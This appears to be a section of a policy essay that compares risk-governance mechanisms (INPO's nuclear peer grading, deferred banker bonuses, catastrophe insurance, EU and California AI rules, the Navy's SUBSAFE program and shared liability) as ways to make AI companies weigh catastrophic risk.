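INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin), according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The company's chief executive hears the grade privately. Then, at an annual conference, INPO's president shows all the chief executives every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot.

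This solves a problem from the Boeing and BP cases, where specific warnings may never have reached the companies' leaders. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that Michael Morris, whose company owned two reactors and dozens of other power plants, said he was always clear about what was happening at the reactors but "less so" about two of his coal units. He is one executive praising a body he belonged to, and he had other reasons to watch a reactor closely. But the comparison is useful because the same person was following some risks more closely than others.

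Insurance adds to the pressure. The utilities own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It can see INPO's grades and charges less for sites with good grades. It would probably also drop a company that left INPO.

The threat of losing insurance coverage may matter more to nuclear plants than the discount for a good safety record. When a plant's separate liability insurance cost about $800,000 a year, the discount was at most 20%, or $160,000. An INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

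### Why INPO needed the regulator

Unlike INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can legally close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but found the company's response inadequate. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Pressure from other companies worked only after the government had closed the plant.

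The chemical industry tried something similar with weaker enforcement. In 1989, its American trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program in which companies assessed their own progress, with no outside check required. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, concluded that such programs are hard to sustain without explicit penalties. A careless company can join, do little and look as responsible as the other members. King and Lenox wrote that DuPont depended so much on the industry's reputation that it would gain by joining regardless of what its rivals did. Yet two years after the program began, DuPont's executives refused to pay for a study of C8.

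### Whether the plants became safer

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median reactor ran at above 91% and most plants had none, according to INPO. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

INPO doesn't deserve all of the credit, because the NRC was also watching the plants and the operators were gaining experience. Like Transocean's injury rates, these figures count fairly common events, though emergency shutdowns are a better warning of a reactor accident than minor injuries are of a blowout.

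The lack of another meltdown is weaker evidence of INPO's effect than it seems. About 100 reactors running for 45 years add up to 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 1%, but at 1 in 5,000 it would be 41%. We can therefore rule out a high risk of meltdown, but we can't tell from this record whether INPO cut a small risk by half.

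The industry has also had at least one near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a radiation release. Industry and government inspectors had both missed the corrosion, and the NRC had let the plant postpone its shutdown for inspection. GAO, Congress's auditor, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

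Profit-seeking owners don't seem to have made nuclear reactors less safe. After states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller and less significant effect. An owner loses money whenever a reactor stops, so profit encourages the everyday reliability these studies measure, but it doesn't make the owner consider the harm a meltdown would do to people nearby.

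### Could AI companies copy it?

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, doubts that other industries can easily copy it. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), he points out that the utilities had all been through the same crisis, used nearly identical technology, competed little and had no trade secrets to protect. AI companies compete fiercely and guard their methods. Anthropic kept some of METR's evidence from being published, and it would presumably be even less willing to let OpenAI's engineers spend two weeks in its offices.

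Even the nuclear industry may struggle to keep its system going. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that of nine companies in a US government program to start up new kinds of reactors quickly, only one was in INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. That July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, and its chair has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If Peach Bottom is a guide, a weaker NRC would make INPO weaker too.

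INPO mainly corrects misjudged probabilities, by repeatedly reminding executives of dangers they might otherwise forget. Because the companies share insurance and a reputation, each one also loses something when another has an accident. But the industry still has little reason to consider harm beyond its own losses.

### Making bankers wait for their bonuses

After the 2008 crisis, European governments tried to lengthen bankers' time horizons. From 2011, EU rules made banks defer at least 40% of senior staff's bonuses for three to five years. Britain later let banks claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, and from 2016 it made the most senior managers wait up to seven years for their deferred pay.

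In the worked example, a leader who had to keep her whole stake for seven years would bear 70% of the ten-year risk. Her break-even probability would be about 4.3%, fairly close to the company's 3%. If she had to wait only four years, it would be 7.5%. In October 2025, British regulators cut the wait for senior bankers to four years, partly to help London compete with other financial centers.

It's hard to tell how well the longer waits worked, because regulators were also making banks hold more capital, which reduces risk too. In a laboratory experiment by Bank of England researchers, people chose safer projects when they could lose their bonuses later, but the effect weakened when they had to hit a performance target to get any bonus.

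The economists Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp show that, in theory, a moderate delay in a manager's pay can make her more careful under some conditions, while a very long delay makes her less careful. A bank has to pay her more to make up for the delay, so it may redesign her contract in a way that rewards safety less.

Banks can also work around pay rules. When the EU capped bonuses in 2014, banks raised executives' fixed pay instead, and a study by Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found no reduction in risk-taking. The cap limited the size of bonuses rather than their timing, so this finding is only indirect evidence about deferral. Britain abolished its cap in 2023.

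The United States never finished its version. In 2010, Congress told six agencies to ban pay that encouraged inappropriate risks at large financial companies. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and four of them tried again in 2024, but none of the proposals took effect. A narrower US rule makes listed companies recover executives' bonuses when the companies correct their accounts. Like Anthropic's clawback, it wouldn't recover a bonus just because an executive hid a danger.

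Deferral corrects short horizons if the wait is long enough, mainly among hired executives, but it leaves the harm to outsiders uncounted.

### Insurers that put a price on rare disasters

An insurance premium turns a large, uncertain loss into a smaller bill that comes due every year. A leader can't ignore that bill as she might a small probability, and she has to pay it while she is still in charge. In principle, insurance therefore corrects for both misjudged probabilities and short time horizons.

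Trout thinks insurers judge rare disasters better than other companies do. They use statistics instead of intuition, and the surviving ones have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain. Regulators also test whether insurers could survive rare events. EU rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to be 99.5% confident of surviving the next year, so it should fail only about once in 200 years.

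However, an insurer could meet the EU standard and still have no money set aside for the accident in the worked example, which has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, or once in 1,000 years.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for an accident. Trout accepts this and argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh this effect. Government programs have often priced risk badly. The US terrorism insurance program charges essentially flat rates, and there is evidence that the program made insurers less careful.

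Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more skeptical. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, has done little to make companies more secure. Insurers lacked good data on which precautions worked, and the threats kept changing. Fear of lawsuits also led companies to keep the details of break-ins confidential, so insurers learned less from each one. AI insurers would face the same problems and would also have no past catastrophes to learn from.

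Trout proposes to address some of this by requiring a few leading developers to buy catastrophe coverage from a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. That insurer wouldn't have to underprice the risk to win customers, and it would see every developer's mistakes. Trout's employer, which insures AI risks, could gain from the requirement, although he says it didn't fund the research. His plan fits the nuclear evidence better than the cyber evidence, since the nuclear insurer also belongs to its customers and relies on detailed inspections.

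Schwarcz and Wolff still seem right that premiums alone won't do much. Suppose the hypothetical company had to buy $20 billion of coverage. At a 1% risk, the expected payout is $200 million, far less than the $30 billion the company gains by releasing early. Even if the insurer put the risk at 10%, the expected payout would be only $2 billion. A premium based on the full $10,000 billion of harm would change the decision, but no insurer could pay the claim. Compulsory insurance would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's power to refuse coverage, and the insurer would have to be willing to refuse one of its few customers.

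### What the new AI rules ask of boards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to dealing with incentives directly. Its safety chapter calls for developers to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company, including the board, and to give whoever is responsible enough staff, money and computing power. It also calls for a "healthy risk culture", in which incentives discourage excessive risk-taking and the staff who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased. A company could partly meet this by paying its evaluators in cash, though the code doesn't require it.

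OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The EU law behind it binds all of them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales. A company with annual sales of $67 billion, about Anthropic's recent rate, could be fined roughly $2 billion. That might be enough to make it take the paperwork seriously, but it's much less than $30 billion. The code could lengthen companies' time horizons and protect honest evaluators, but it leaves most of the harm to outsiders out of a company's calculation.

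California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about information. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who report dangers. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise warnings, and update officers and directors on those warnings at least every quarter. A similar system might have helped Boeing's board before the first 737 MAX crash.

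SB 53 could therefore help directors who misjudge a risk because nobody has told them about it. It doesn't regulate executives' pay or limit how much risk a board can accept. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 1/30,000 of the gain from releasing early in the worked example.

In the White House accord of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force. An auditor could catch an overconfident estimate, and a committee could make sure that directors hear about it, but neither would necessarily make the company put society's interest ahead of its own.

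In 2004, the US securities regulator started a voluntary program that trusted big investment banks to assess much of their own risk. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the regulator's chairman ended the program, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

The US Navy gives its safety officials more power than an auditor usually has. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy created the SUBSAFE program. Under it, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks that everyone follows the rules.

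At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 16 more submarines by 2011. It lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines, though the uncertified *Scorpion* sank in 1968. Better technology surely helped, and the old rate includes some very primitive submarines. Still, this is stronger evidence than the nuclear industry's record, because submarine accidents used to be common enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain their disappearance. An AI company could similarly stop the executives in charge of a launch from overruling the people who judge whether a model is safe. None of the three sets of AI rules clearly requires this.

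### Making rivals pay for each other's accidents

Friedman proposes changing how much AI companies stand to lose. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. Riskier companies would owe more, based on a formula that might include computing power and AI revenue. He modeled the idea on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

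Suppose five developers are each worth $1,000 billion, and one is about to release the model in the worked example. An accident would now bankrupt the other four as well.

| | Expected loss at a 1% risk | Gain from the early release |
|---|---|---|
| The company releasing the model | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| The other four companies together | $40 billion | $0 |
| All five | $50 billion | $30 billion |

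The company releasing the model faces the same calculation as before, since it could already lose everything. But the other four now have a strong reason to stop it. They could pay it $25 billion to wait, and all five would be better off. The break-even probability for the industry as a whole is 0.6%, much closer to society's 0.27% than to the single company's 3%.

The proposal could also help when one leader is much more optimistic than the rest. At present, her rivals cannot stop her from releasing a model they think is too dangerous. If they had to pay for an accident it caused, they would have a reason to demand outside audits or share safety tools with her. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that companies could agree on such measures. The exemption would have to be narrow, because rivals could also use a safety agreement to keep prices high.

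A company might take more risks if its rivals could have to pay for the damage. Friedman would usually make rivals pay only after the company responsible had run out of money. He would allow exceptions for a company whose collapse might itself be dangerous, and that company could repay its rivals over time. But leaders might come to expect an exception, just as bankers might expect a rescue.

American nuclear operators already have a limited version of this arrangement. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The whole pool is about $16 billion. Because of the cap, a nuclear owner can survive another company's accident. Friedman's plan has no cap, so it might bankrupt the careful developers along with the reckless one. Adding a cap would prevent that but give developers less reason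 to watch each other.

Shared liability deals with part of the harm to outsiders, and it could ease the race between companies. It wouldn't help if all five leaders wrongly thought the risk was close to zero, or if they all planned to sell their shares before an accident could happen. It also wouldn't apply to developers in countries without the rule, and it couldn't compensate anyone if the accident killed everyone. Even in the example, the four surviving companies could pay at most $4,000 billion of the $10,000 billion in damages.
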